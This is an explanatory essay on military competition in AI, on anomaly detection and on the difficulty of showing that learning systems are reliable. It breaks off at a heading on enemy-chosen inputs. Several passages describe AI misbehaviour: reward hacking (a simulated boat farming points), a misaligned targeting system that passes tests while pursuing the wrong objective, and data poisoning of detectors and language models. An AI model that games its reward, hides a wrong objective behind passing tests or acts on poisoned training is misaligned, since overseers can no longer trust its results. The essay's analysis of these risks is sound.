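# Military competition in AI and the deployment of learning systems before their reliability is understood

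## The argument and the terms it uses

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or drafting a plan. Most of it now comes from machine learning, in which developers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The Congressional Research Service (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, found that the US was researching AI for intelligence, logistics, cyberspace, command and control, and vehicles. Since the 2010s, writers on national security have worried that states will deploy learning systems before anyone knows how often or in what way they fail, because each state fears that a rival will deploy them first.

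That worry contains several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

1. Nobody can yet establish how learning systems will perform in war.
2. Armed forces field them anyway.
3. Rivalry between states is a cause of this.
4. Human supervisors will not reliably stop the failures before they do serious harm.

Therefore, the argument runs, states need rules for these systems, which each may adopt separately or several may agree on jointly.

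The first premise concerns what people know about a system's reliability before it is deployed. Reliability means the probability that a system does what its users intend, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A target-recognition program might work very well in a desert war, but the premise would still hold if nobody had a sound way of knowing that beforehand. Whether armed forces deploy programs without this knowledge is a factual question that outsiders can check as far as secrecy allows.

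The claim about rivalry is harder to test because it is causal. An armed force may buy immature software because it fears an enemy, but also because a vendor sold it well or a minister wanted something to announce. The reason matters because a government can fix domestic causes of haste by itself. If it is rushing out of fear of rivals, however, slowing down alone will make it feel exposed, so an agreement with those rivals is worth much more effort.

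The argument depends heavily on its claim about supervisors. Much military AI is used by a person who is free to ignore its output. If such people catch the mistakes, unreliable software mostly just wastes money, and a state could field it early and learn from the errors.

Besides the four premises, the conclusion assumes that states would keep the rules and that going slower would do less harm than the failures would. Officials at the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, dispute the second assumption. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. The remark is also modest evidence for the rivalry premise, since it shows an official citing rivalry in public, but it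 does not show that rivalry drove any particular decision to field a system.

### Kinds of machine learning

The kinds of machine learning differ in what developers give the program to learn from. In supervised learning, they give it examples that people have labelled with the right answer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the example of telling apples from tomatoes. Both are round, red and shiny with a green stem, so it would be hard to write a rule that separates them, but a program can learn the difference from enough labelled pictures of each.

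The obvious military use of machine learning is target recognition. Engineers once built and measured models of each target and coded the data into the software by hand, as the scientific advisory group JASON recounted in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). With machine learning, they can collect pictures of targets and non-targets and let the algorithm find the boundary between them. When the enemy fields a new vehicle, they retrain the system.

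In unsupervised learning, a program looks for structure, groups or unusual cases in unlabeled data. CNAS gives the example of a program that groups financial transactions by time, amount and sender, so that a payment outside the usual clusters stands out as possible fraud. A navy could do the same with months of ship tracks. The program would flag a vessel that moves unlike the others, but someone would still have to work out what the movement means and whether the vessel is hostile.

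Self-supervised learning also does without human labels, but the data supply a right answer for the program to check itself against. Developers train a language model by feeding it a sentence one word at a time and using the next word as the correct answer. JASON described this procedure and the autoencoder, a network that encodes an image in an intermediate form and then has to reconstruct the original from it. Since the input doubles as the answer, "any dataset is a labeled data set". Many writers classify these methods as unsupervised learning, which is defensible but blurs a useful distinction. The chatbots that the Pentagon now offers its staff use models trained this way, though their developers also tune the models afterwards with human examples and ratings.

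In reinforcement learning, developers supply a score, and the program generates its own experience by trying actions, usually in a simulation, and keeping those that raise the score. A program might fly thousands of simulated dogfights and earn points for each one it wins. But a program can also raise its score in ways the developers did not intend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned the defence community about this problem, called "reward hacking", in a 2018 white paper. Its example was a simulated speedboat that circled to collect bonus points and never finished the race. Misalignment is the pursuit of an objective other than the intended one, and it can occur in programs as simple as the speedboat's.

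Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of adjustable connections. Developers can train these networks with labeled data, with unlabeled data, or by reward.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

"Supervised", as used above, refers to labels in the training data, but in military documents it refers to a person watching the machine at work. The Department of Defense's earlier directive on autonomous weapons allowed "human-supervised" weapons to select and engage targets when defending manned bases and platforms against sudden or massed attack, so long as they did not select people as targets.

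The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that sense of the word. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override.

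Two cases show how much the meanings differ. Suppose an intelligence unit runs an anomaly detector over those ship tracks. Nobody labelled the data, so the training was unsupervised. But the operation is supervised, because an analyst reads every alarm and nothing happens until she decides whether it deserves attention. This supervision is incomplete, since she sees the false alarms but never the ships that the detector missed.

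Suppose an attack drone has an image classifier that its makers trained on thousands of labelled pictures of armoured vehicles, which is ordinary supervised learning. The enemy jams the radio link, and the drone keeps searching and attacks whatever the classifier marks as a tank. No person checks the target, so the operation is unsupervised.

The Department of Defense addressed nearly this situation in the earlier directive. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not select targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could still fly on to a target that the operator had chosen before the jamming. The rule depended on who had selected the target, not on how the classifier had learned.

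The two properties also vary independently within a single product. If operators set an anomaly detector on a computer network to disconnect suspicious machines by itself, its operation becomes unsupervised although its training has not changed. Training without labels bears mainly on the premise about knowledge, since testers may have no agreed right answer to score against, while operation without a check bears on the premise about supervisors.

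"Autonomy" is also ambiguous. JASON complained that the word covers both freedom of will and the "much more prosaic" ability to follow a complicated set of rules in response to sensors, and that talk of autonomous weapons could confuse the public. A weapon can select its own targets without having goals of its own.

### Where an error does harm

Armed forces use learning systems for very different jobs, and a failure rate that is tolerable in one would be unacceptable in another. The table orders these uses by how directly a wrong output leads to injury or damage.

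| Use | Example | What comes between the error and the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Drafting a report or a memo | Someone has to believe the text and act on it |
| Intelligence analysis | Picking out vehicles in drone footage | An analyst passes the mistake on, and a commander relies on it |
| Decision support | Recommending targets or plans | A person approves the recommendation |
| Cyber operations | Cutting off a computer that looks compromised | Often nothing, though the owner can usually restore the machine |
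| Autonomous weapons | A drone that selects and attacks a vehicle | Nothing, unless an operator overrides it in time |

Office work is by far the best-documented military use of AI. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, had more than 2 million users in a single week of September 2026, according to Graham. Staff use it for tasks such as writing reports to Congress, and officials have boasted about this (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). But the platform is for unclassified work, and neither Pentagon nor OpenAI officials intend its models for combat, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The department is developing models for classified networks and warfighting separately, so the wide use of GenAI.mil is not proof that the United States is rushing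 untested AI into battle.

Still, the rows overlap. Military Times also relays the department's account of how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. By that account, nine writers finished in six weeks a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Although this order was for an exercise, operations orders tell units what to do, so a mistake in one can affect operations as well as paperwork.

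Decision support's place in the table is the most open to dispute. A person formally makes the decision, but people tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it (automation bias), and an officer with only seconds to decide may add very little to the machine's choice. EFF therefore advised militaries against putting people in positions where algorithmic recommendations effectively shape their decisions, which it treated as hardly safer than removing the people. Its white paper also gives a reason to rank cyber operations below weapons. Engineers can generally recover from cascading failures in communications and finance, but they may not be able to recover from a cascade among systems that select targets and open fire.

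### Where the argument came from

Concern about weapons that fail is older than the current wave of machine learning. The Pentagon wrote its November 2012 directive to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons autonomy* noted at the time. The directive listed human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyberattack among the causes of such failures.

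The idea of a race reached the wider public through an open letter that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 others had signed it by the launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) page now shows 34,378 signatories.

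The signatories reasoned that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Because such weapons need no costly or rare materials, they would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories therefore asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They did not argue that the weapons would be unreliable. If anything, they assumed the weapons would work, since an assassin would have little use for a drone that cannot tell its victim from a bystander. The letter therefore supports the premise about military rivalry, while the premise that systems are deployed before their reliability is understood comes from other sources.

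JASON supplied that in its January 2017 study for the Pentagon. It found deep neural networks "immature" in reliability, accountability, verification and related qualities that engineers call the "ilities", and thought the problem might be intrinsic. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will respond to every possible input. War produces many rare cases, in which two networks trained differently for the same job will probably give different results.

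JASON illustrated how odd the errors can be with a photograph of a panda that a network had identified correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise to a human eye, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, though people still see a panda. JASON observed that meeting 80 per cent of the need is sometimes enough in commercial products, while many military uses require the other 20 per cent as well. Testers would have to probe beyond expected behaviour, because developers cannot think of every serious error in advance.

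JASON expected AI to become integral to most future Pentagon systems and wanted the department to fund AI's development into a proper engineering discipline, so the group was not an opponent of military AI. It had no briefings on Pentagon development programmes, so its findings concern the technology of 2016 and are not evidence of what the armed forces were fielding.

Between 2018 and 2021, policy writers joined the two lines of thought. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, did so in 2018, as did Paul Scharre in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scharre denied that there was an arms race but feared that belief in one would lead states to cut testing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wanted militaries to keep machine learning out of target selection and fire control for the near future and direct it towards logistics, maintenance and cyber defence.

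Some people doubted even then that the problem had arrived. In *Policy Roundtable*, a collection of essays introduced by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, the engineer Missy Cummings wrote that very few deployed military systems relied on AI at all, and that drones flew on hand-written rules. The editors added that armed forces want their weapons to work and that safety is "another way of saying effectiveness", an objection that anyone who believes militaries are reckless has to answer. But the Congressional Research Service had already reported that algorithms were helping to speed up target identification in Iraq and Syria.

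General-purpose language models then changed the subject of the argument. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $800 million to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and in December it opened GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The department's 2026 AI strategy called for even faster adoption. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that by July 2026 staff had built more than 100,000 custom agents on the platform, and that the department planned to extend it to higher classification levels.

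Models go through security testing before they reach GenAI.mil, with the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency involved, according to a former official cited by Military Times. But security testing doesn't establish whether a model's answers are right, and that question has become harder to define. Testers can write down the task of a tank classifier, but the users of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, come up with its tasks after the purchase. Nobody has therefore specified the "stated conditions" that the definition of reliability refers to.

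## Unsupervised learning in intelligence, cyber defence and military AI models

Security agencies collect far more data than they can label. The computers on a large network may record millions of events a day, nearly all of them harmless, and nobody has time to label them all. Unsupervised learning can use this unlabelled data, but testers then have no correct answers to score the model against.

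### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector starts from a record of past events, each written as a list of numbers, x. For a ship, the numbers might be its position, speed and heading. Developers fit a model p(x) to the record, so that common kinds of event get a high probability and rare ones a low probability. When a new event arrives, the software computes

score(x) = −log p(x)

and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold that the operators have chosen. With natural logarithms, an event with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 6.9, and an event with a probability of one in a million scores about 13.8. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also flags more harmless events.

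Real events usually have too many features to estimate p(x) accurately, so developers use substitutes. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each event from the rest. Unusual events need fewer splits. An autoencoder, the network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, makes larger errors on unusual events than on familiar ones, so the error can serve as the score.

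Network defenders have wanted anomaly detectors for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts them with signature detection, in which defenders decide in advance what an attack looks like. Signatures catch known attacks quickly but have trouble with new ones. An anomaly detector could catch a new attack, or a thief using a stolen password, because neither behaves like the account's owner.

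Researchers apply the same idea to AIS, the system through which ships broadcast their identity and position. A ship that slows down and lingers above a seabed cable might deserve a closer look, but what counts as unusual depends on the ship. A trawler going in circles is probably fishing, while a container ship doing so is odd. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) found that detection improved when the software took account of a vessel's type and navigational status. This is civil research, and a navy's detectors may do better or worse.

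### Clustering

Clustering software sorts items into groups by similarity. In k-means, a common method, the user picks the number of groups and the program places a centre for each at random. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A signals unit could group intercepted radar pulses this way by frequency and length, and might find that each group comes from one type of radar.

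Intelligence agencies call the routine they observe by watching a person or place for weeks a "pattern of life", such as where someone sleeps, when he travels and whom he meets. With phone locations for a whole city, software can group phones that move in similar ways. An analyst who knows that three phones in a group belong to militants may suspect the owners of the other forty, but they could be neighbours or men who work the same night shift. That mistake matters most where an army scores individuals as possible targets, as Israel has reportedly done.

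Developers also have to decide what "similar" means. Grouping phones by overnight location produces households, while grouping them by calls produces circles of friends. Neither grouping is wrong, so testers may have no single correct answer to check the result against.

### Self-supervised pre-training

Next-word prediction is the first stage in building a language model, hence "pre-training". For a text of T words, developers adjust the model to make this loss as small as possible:

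L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

At each position t, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a word to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. The training software changes the model's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over an enormous amount of text. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.)

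This loss is the anomaly score averaged over a text. Predicting words well requires knowledge of grammar and many facts, which is why training on this simple task can produce a model that summarises reports. But the loss measures how closely the model's predictions match the training text, so a model can lower it by repeating falsehoods that are common in that text.

Developers can train satellite-image models in much the same way. They hide patches of a picture, have the network fill them in, and use the difference between the guess and the hidden patch as the loss. Then they train the network on a small set of labelled pictures for a task such as finding missile launchers. This helps a lot when an agency has a vast archive but only a few confirmed pictures of a new launcher. But most of the archive shows sea, fields and roofs, so a network could reach a low loss and still do badly on the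 few pixels that matter to the agency.

The loss alone therefore can't show whether a model is fit for military use. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that governments are adopting such broadly trained models for national security before society has agreed how much risk to accept from them. They add that developers often don't specify the intended application.

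Hage, Schiøtz and colleagues (2026), in *STCAD*, used all three techniques together on a year of national ship-tracking data containing billions of messages. They hid parts of each track and trained a model to fill them in, then clustered the tracks without fixing the number of groups beforehand. They identified irregular tracks by poor reconstruction and failure to fit any cluster. They report a clear separation between normal and anomalous vessels. Because the data had no labels, however, the result separates common from rare behaviour and does not show how many of the rare ships were doing anything wrong.

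### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a military network produces 10 million events a day, 100 of them hostile. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, which sounds excellent. A day's work then looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile events | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless events | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

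Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(hostile | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes an analyst five minutes to check, more than 100 analysts would have to work a full eight-hour shift to get through a day's alarms.

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even a detector that caught every attack would produce about 10,100 alarms, of which about 100 would be real. To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 110,000, less than a hundredth of what it was.

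Axelsson made this argument using the example of a small site that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions. Even if the detector missed nothing and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. He assumed a security officer would tolerate half the alarms being false, and he thought this assumption was generous. Studies of people who ran power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting the detector at that rate.

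Attacks are also hard to pick out in operational data. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre whose work includes government and military applications. A security team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 per cent of alerts concerned successful attacks, and at least 27 per cent concerned failed ones. About 49 per cent were "benign triggers", where the software correctly matched a suspicious event that had an innocent explanation.

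Those alerts came from rules that people had written, so this problem is not limited to learned detectors. Rare threats cause problems for any detector, and learning without labels adds others.

### What the missing labels cost

An anomaly score measures rarity, which is only loosely related to danger. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran five leading anomaly detectors on data from users of two commercial security services. One false alarm came from a user downloading a large number of images during an online meeting. Others came from a standard Windows process that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, which was harmless but uncommon. A careful spy can make harmful activity look ordinary by copying only the files that his job already requires him to open.

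The lack of labels also makes missed attacks hard to count. In the worked example, ten attacks lie among almost ten million events that raised no alarm, so an analyst would have to examine about a million of them to expect to find one. Yang and colleagues could count misses only because forensic investigators had independently documented 11 successful attacks during the period. The network alerts could not have revealed four of those attacks.

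Testers of ship-tracking software have even less evidence to work with. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) notes that no public AIS data carry explicit anomaly labels and that experts' labels are costly and subjective, so current evaluation is regarded as arbitrary. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) offers a numerical quality index that needs no labels. Such an index can help compare detectors consistently, but it depends on its designers' idea of a good anomaly and can't show how many smugglers a detector missed.

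Normal behaviour also changes over time, a form of distribution shift. Xiao and colleagues trained the five detectors on one day's data from a computer whose activity varied constantly, then ran them on the following week. There was no attack that week, but three of the detectors wrongly flagged more than 23 per cent of what they examined. Another, Orthrus, stayed below 1 per cent because it flagged very little in general. In a test on a real attack, in which intruders hijacked cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency, it caught 9 of about 31,700 malicious items.

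War would change normal behaviour more abruptly than anything in that week. Merchant ships would take new routes or switch off their transponders, and headquarters staff would log in from unfamiliar places at three in the morning. If the false-alarm rate in the worked example rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, analysts would face 100,000 false alarms a day when they had the least time to check them. The operators could retrain the detector on wartime data, but those data would include enemy activity, which the detector might then treat as normal.

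Training data can contain hostile activity even in peacetime. Xiao and colleagues studied a real case in which an intruder was inside the computer before anyone began collecting data. Four of the five detectors ranked malicious items above harmless ones about as well as a coin toss would. The fifth, Nodlink, still found the intruder, because the intruder's activity remained rare compared with everything else on the machine. Clean data from a different computer can evidently do as much harm as contaminated data from the computer being monitored. When the researchers trained the detectors on such clean data, the first four remained poor, and Nodlink's score on the ranking measure, where 50 per cent is chance, fell from 94 per cent to 55.

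An enemy may also contaminate the data on purpose. Axelsson already noted that an attacker could teach a detector to accept his activity as ordinary. The makers of language models face a similar risk, because much of their training text comes from the public internet, where anyone can write, and there is too much text for people to read it all.

EFF's white paper called this "data poisoning" and advised militaries to avoid machine learning that is exposed to input from adversaries until researchers understand such attacks better. This advice is in tension with EFF's support for machine learning in cyber defence, because a network detector must process adversaries' input to be useful. One way to reconcile the two is to consider the consequences of error. A fooled detector leaves defenders roughly where they would have been without it, provided that they have kept their other defences.

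### Why anomaly detection rarely left the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why network operators used hardly any of the many machine-learning intrusion detectors that academics had published. Operators relied on signatures instead, although machine learning was doing well at recommending products, filtering spam and reading printed text.

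Their main explanation was that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't belong. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic. It has to treat that sample as covering all harmless traffic, which is the "closed world" of the title.

They gave several further reasons. A bad book recommendation does almost no harm, whereas each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may be a disaster. There is a "semantic gap" between the detector's output, that something is unusual, and the operator's need to know what it means. Ordinary network traffic is also far more varied than people expect. Researchers lack realistic data to test on because organisations guard their traffic. Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet.

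Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for detecting network intrusions. They advised researchers to target a specific threat, keep the task narrow, and find out both how often a detector works and why.

Much of their diagnosis still holds in 2026. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that rules remain dominant in practice for detecting intrusions on individual computers, where analysts need rules they can interpret and adapt to their environment. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies on a related task, using AI to sift alerts raised by other software, and found that few had evidence from production or the field.

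Testing has improved less than one might infer from the published scores. Many researchers use data that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, collected from staged contests between attackers and defenders. Xiao and colleagues found that in one of these datasets, unfamiliar entries made up less than a fifth of the log for over 96 per cent of processes (running programs). On a real computer, this was true of only about 65 per cent of processes, and about 20 per cent produced nothing but unfamiliar entries.

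*GRASP* (2026) suggests that some recent detectors that score almost perfectly on such data may not be detecting anomalies in general. Normal behaviour in one popular dataset changes partway through, so a working anomaly detector should flag some harmless changes along with the attacks, but these systems flag none.

The detectors also performed worse when Xiao and colleagues trained them on one computer and tested them on another. The ranking measure fell by an average of 27 per cent, and by 38 per cent between Windows and Linux. They left each detector at its published settings, so a company that tuned them might do better. But an army that bought a detector based on a demonstration elsewhere would have little idea how it would perform on the army's own computers.

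### What these methods can still find

Labels are still hard to get. According to *Enhancing Anomaly Resilience in Research Networks* (2026), defenders often need unsupervised methods because labelled attacks are scarce. For an attack that no one has made before, there are no examples to label.

Developers who have too few labelled incidents to train a classifier can create artificial ones. Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026) did this in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, distorting real ship tracks to train a supervised classifier to protect undersea infrastructure in the Baltic. On tracks kept back for testing, the classifier ranked an anomalous track above a normal one about 84 per cent of the time. This is a respectable result for the kinds of distortion they chose, but a saboteur may move a ship in a way they did not anticipate.

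The study by Xiao and colleagues is also slightly biased against anomaly detection. They found their real attacks by writing rules and investigating the resulting alerts, so these were attacks that rules can help uncover. The main reason to use an anomaly detector is to find attacks that rules miss, and the test couldn't measure that.

Some evidence suggests that unsupervised learning is useful in live systems. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a detector on a civil mobile-phone network that, without labels, consistently picked out behaviour the network's engineers considered relevant. The engineers still had to separate real problems from statistical oddities and decide when a persistent anomaly had become normal. They also knew about planned changes to their own network, but an enemy would not share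 its plans.

Unsupervised methods may work best after other software has filtered out most of the harmless events. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) tested an isolation forest and an autoencoder on 74,909 alerts that analysts had already judged. Each method ranked groups of similar alerts. Only 4.1 per cent of the alerts in the isolation forest's top 32 groups were harmless, as were 0.7 per cent of those in the autoencoder's top 32.

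However, half of the alerts in that test were real threats. At that rate, even the detector in the worked example would be right in 99.9 per cent of its alarms. Both methods also relied on a category that the alerting software had already assigned, which predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly by itself. Without that category, both methods did worse than chance. The autoencoder had learned only from records that analysts had confirmed as harmless, so it still depended on a good deal of human labelling. The models also failed when they were moved to another organisation with different alerting software.

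Analysts can get through more alarms if software sorts them first. Xiao and colleagues clustered the processes that Nodlink had flagged and dismissed the kinds that occurred often, which cut its false-alarm rate from about 25 to about 10 per cent. An analyst who then examined one process from each cluster had about a third as many to check. Yang and colleagues likewise found that rare alert patterns could help separate true attacks from other alerts. Xiao's method treats frequent activity as harmless, though, so an intruder who repeats the same actions often enough might go unnoticed.

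A second filter can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose that analysts, with or without software, discard 99 per cent of the false alarms in the worked example and keep 90 per cent of the real ones. That leaves about 100 false alarms and 81 real ones, which a small team can investigate properly, but 19 of the 100 attacks now get through instead of 10.

It may be optimistic to expect people to keep 90 per cent. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites research in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. It also describes an experiment in which people trained on alarms that were real 52 per cent of the time later caught more threats, and made fewer false accusations, than people trained on alarms that were real 12 per cent of the time. Even the lower of those rates is well above the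 rate in the worked example, where fewer than 1 per cent of alarms are real.

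## What reliability means for a learning system and why it is hard to show

Testers of an anomaly detector struggle because nobody has labelled the attacks in their data. Testers of a tank classifier can count its mistakes on thousands of labelled pictures, but they may still be unable to say how often it will fail in the next war.

### Reliability, accuracy, robustness and alignment

A reliability figure means little until someone specifies the task, the conditions and the number of uses. Suppose a classifier names the right vehicle in 99 of every 100 daylight pictures taken from a kilometre away. If the chance of failure on each use is p, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance of getting through n uses without a failure is

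R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a drone has a 1 per cent chance of misclassifying each vehicle, and its errors are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of classifying 100 vehicles without a mistake.

Developers more often publish average accuracy, the share of test examples that a program gets right, which can be very misleading. If a test set contains 950 civilian lorries and 50 tanks, a program that answers "lorry" every time is 95 per cent accurate but never identifies a tank. Average accuracy also gives the same weight to mistaking a tank for a lorry, which wastes an opportunity, as to mistaking a school bus for a tank, which may kill children. CNAS (2025) cautioned Pentagon testers that technical scores may not reflect how well a system performs in operations.

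In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kuntz (2025) distinguishes accuracy from robustness. Soldiers in the field need accuracy, meaning that the program will recognise enemy tanks, and only enemy tanks, in the battle they are fighting. Commanders planning an operation need robustness, meaning confidence that the program will work in a future battle that nobody can fully describe. Robustness in this sense is close to what this account calls reliability. Engineers also use "robustness" more narrowly, to mean performance when an enemy is trying to cause mistakes, and this account uses the word in that sense from here on.

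Alignment concerns the objective a system pursues. The CNAS working paper *Off Target* (2026) argues that misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. More capability usually helps an unreliable system, but a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will get better at finding them. It may also pass its tests if the wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour under test conditions. And its errors are more likely to compound, because they all serve the same wrong objective.

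### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose testers run n trials and see no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of a clean run. Statisticians therefore work out how high p could be before a clean run became surprising, by convention less than 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. If the system fails once during the tests, they need more than half as many trials again to make the same claim.

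| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 | about 95 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,500 |

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially demanding for a large war. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). A program that identified that many targets at that failure rate would get about 13 of them wrong. (AI tools helped to plan those operations, but this is an illustration of scale, not an estimate of their errors.)

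The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand video frames from one flight past one tank are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. If they ran 2,900 trials in the desert and 100 in snow, a record of no failures would still be consistent with a 3 per cent failure rate in snow. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 separately for every combination of four terrains, four seasons and three degrees of camouflage, they would need 144,000 trials without a failure. They could run many of these in a simulator, but they would then have to show that the simulated conditions resemble those of war.

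The same arithmetic applies to older weapons, but their makers also have other evidence. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 10 tonnes and then 20 can be fairly sure it will hold 15. With conventional software, CNAS notes, engineers can trace the explicit rules to check what a program will do. They can't do this with a neural network, and they can't safely assume that it will treat similar inputs alike, as the panda image misclassified as a gibbon showed. Testers of learning systems therefore have to rely much more on counting failures.

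### When the war differs from the test

A system's overall failure rate is an average over the conditions it meets:

p = Σ (share of uses in condition c) × (failure rate in condition c)

Suppose a classifier fails on 0.1 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 5 per cent in fog. If a tenth of the test pictures show fog, its overall failure rate in testing is about 0.6 per cent. In a campaign where nine-tenths of the pictures show fog, the same program fails on about 4.5 per cent. This is a mild case of distribution shift, because the testers included some fog and could have calculated the new rate. They could not do this for a condition missing from the tests, because they would not have measured how often the classifier fails in it.

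Kuntz calls the problem "drift". She imagines an intelligence service that trains a program to find army camps using photographs of Russian exercises in a forest, taken in winter when the trees are bare. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are better camouflaged, and the program may no longer be accurate enough to help with targeting. In another of her examples, both armies use Russian tanks. The classifier may still recognise the tanks as well as it did in testing, but identifying a tank as Russian no longer shows that it belongs to the enemy.

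The objects may also look the same but be more or less common than before. Kuntz describes soldiers who label pictures of household items as suspect or harmless, so that a program can learn which ones guerrillas use. Their commanders send them first to the villages with the most guerrillas, where they correctly label many items suspect. When a patrol later uses the program in a village with hardly any guerrillas, the program flags the belongings of innocent people.

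Testing can even make a system worse in places where nobody tests it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) considers a weapon trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. Each time its makers adjust it to fix a problem there, they may fit it more closely to European conditions. It could then perform badly in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical conditions.

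These hypothetical cases don't show how large the effect would be for a given weapon. But the intrusion detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested did worse on unfamiliar computers, and battlefields are likely to vary at least as much as office computers do.

Armed forces can reduce this problem. Kuntz reports that businesses measure how far incoming data have drifted from the training data and replace old examples on a schedule. She also expects programs that combine several sensors to lose less accuracy when conditions change. A vehicle with the shape, metal content and heat signature of a Russian tank probably is one, whatever the season. She would like units in fast-changing battles to be able to collect new data and retrain a classifier themselves. That could restore its accuracy, but the retrained classifier would be a different program from the one that passed the tests.

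### Inputs that an enemy chooses

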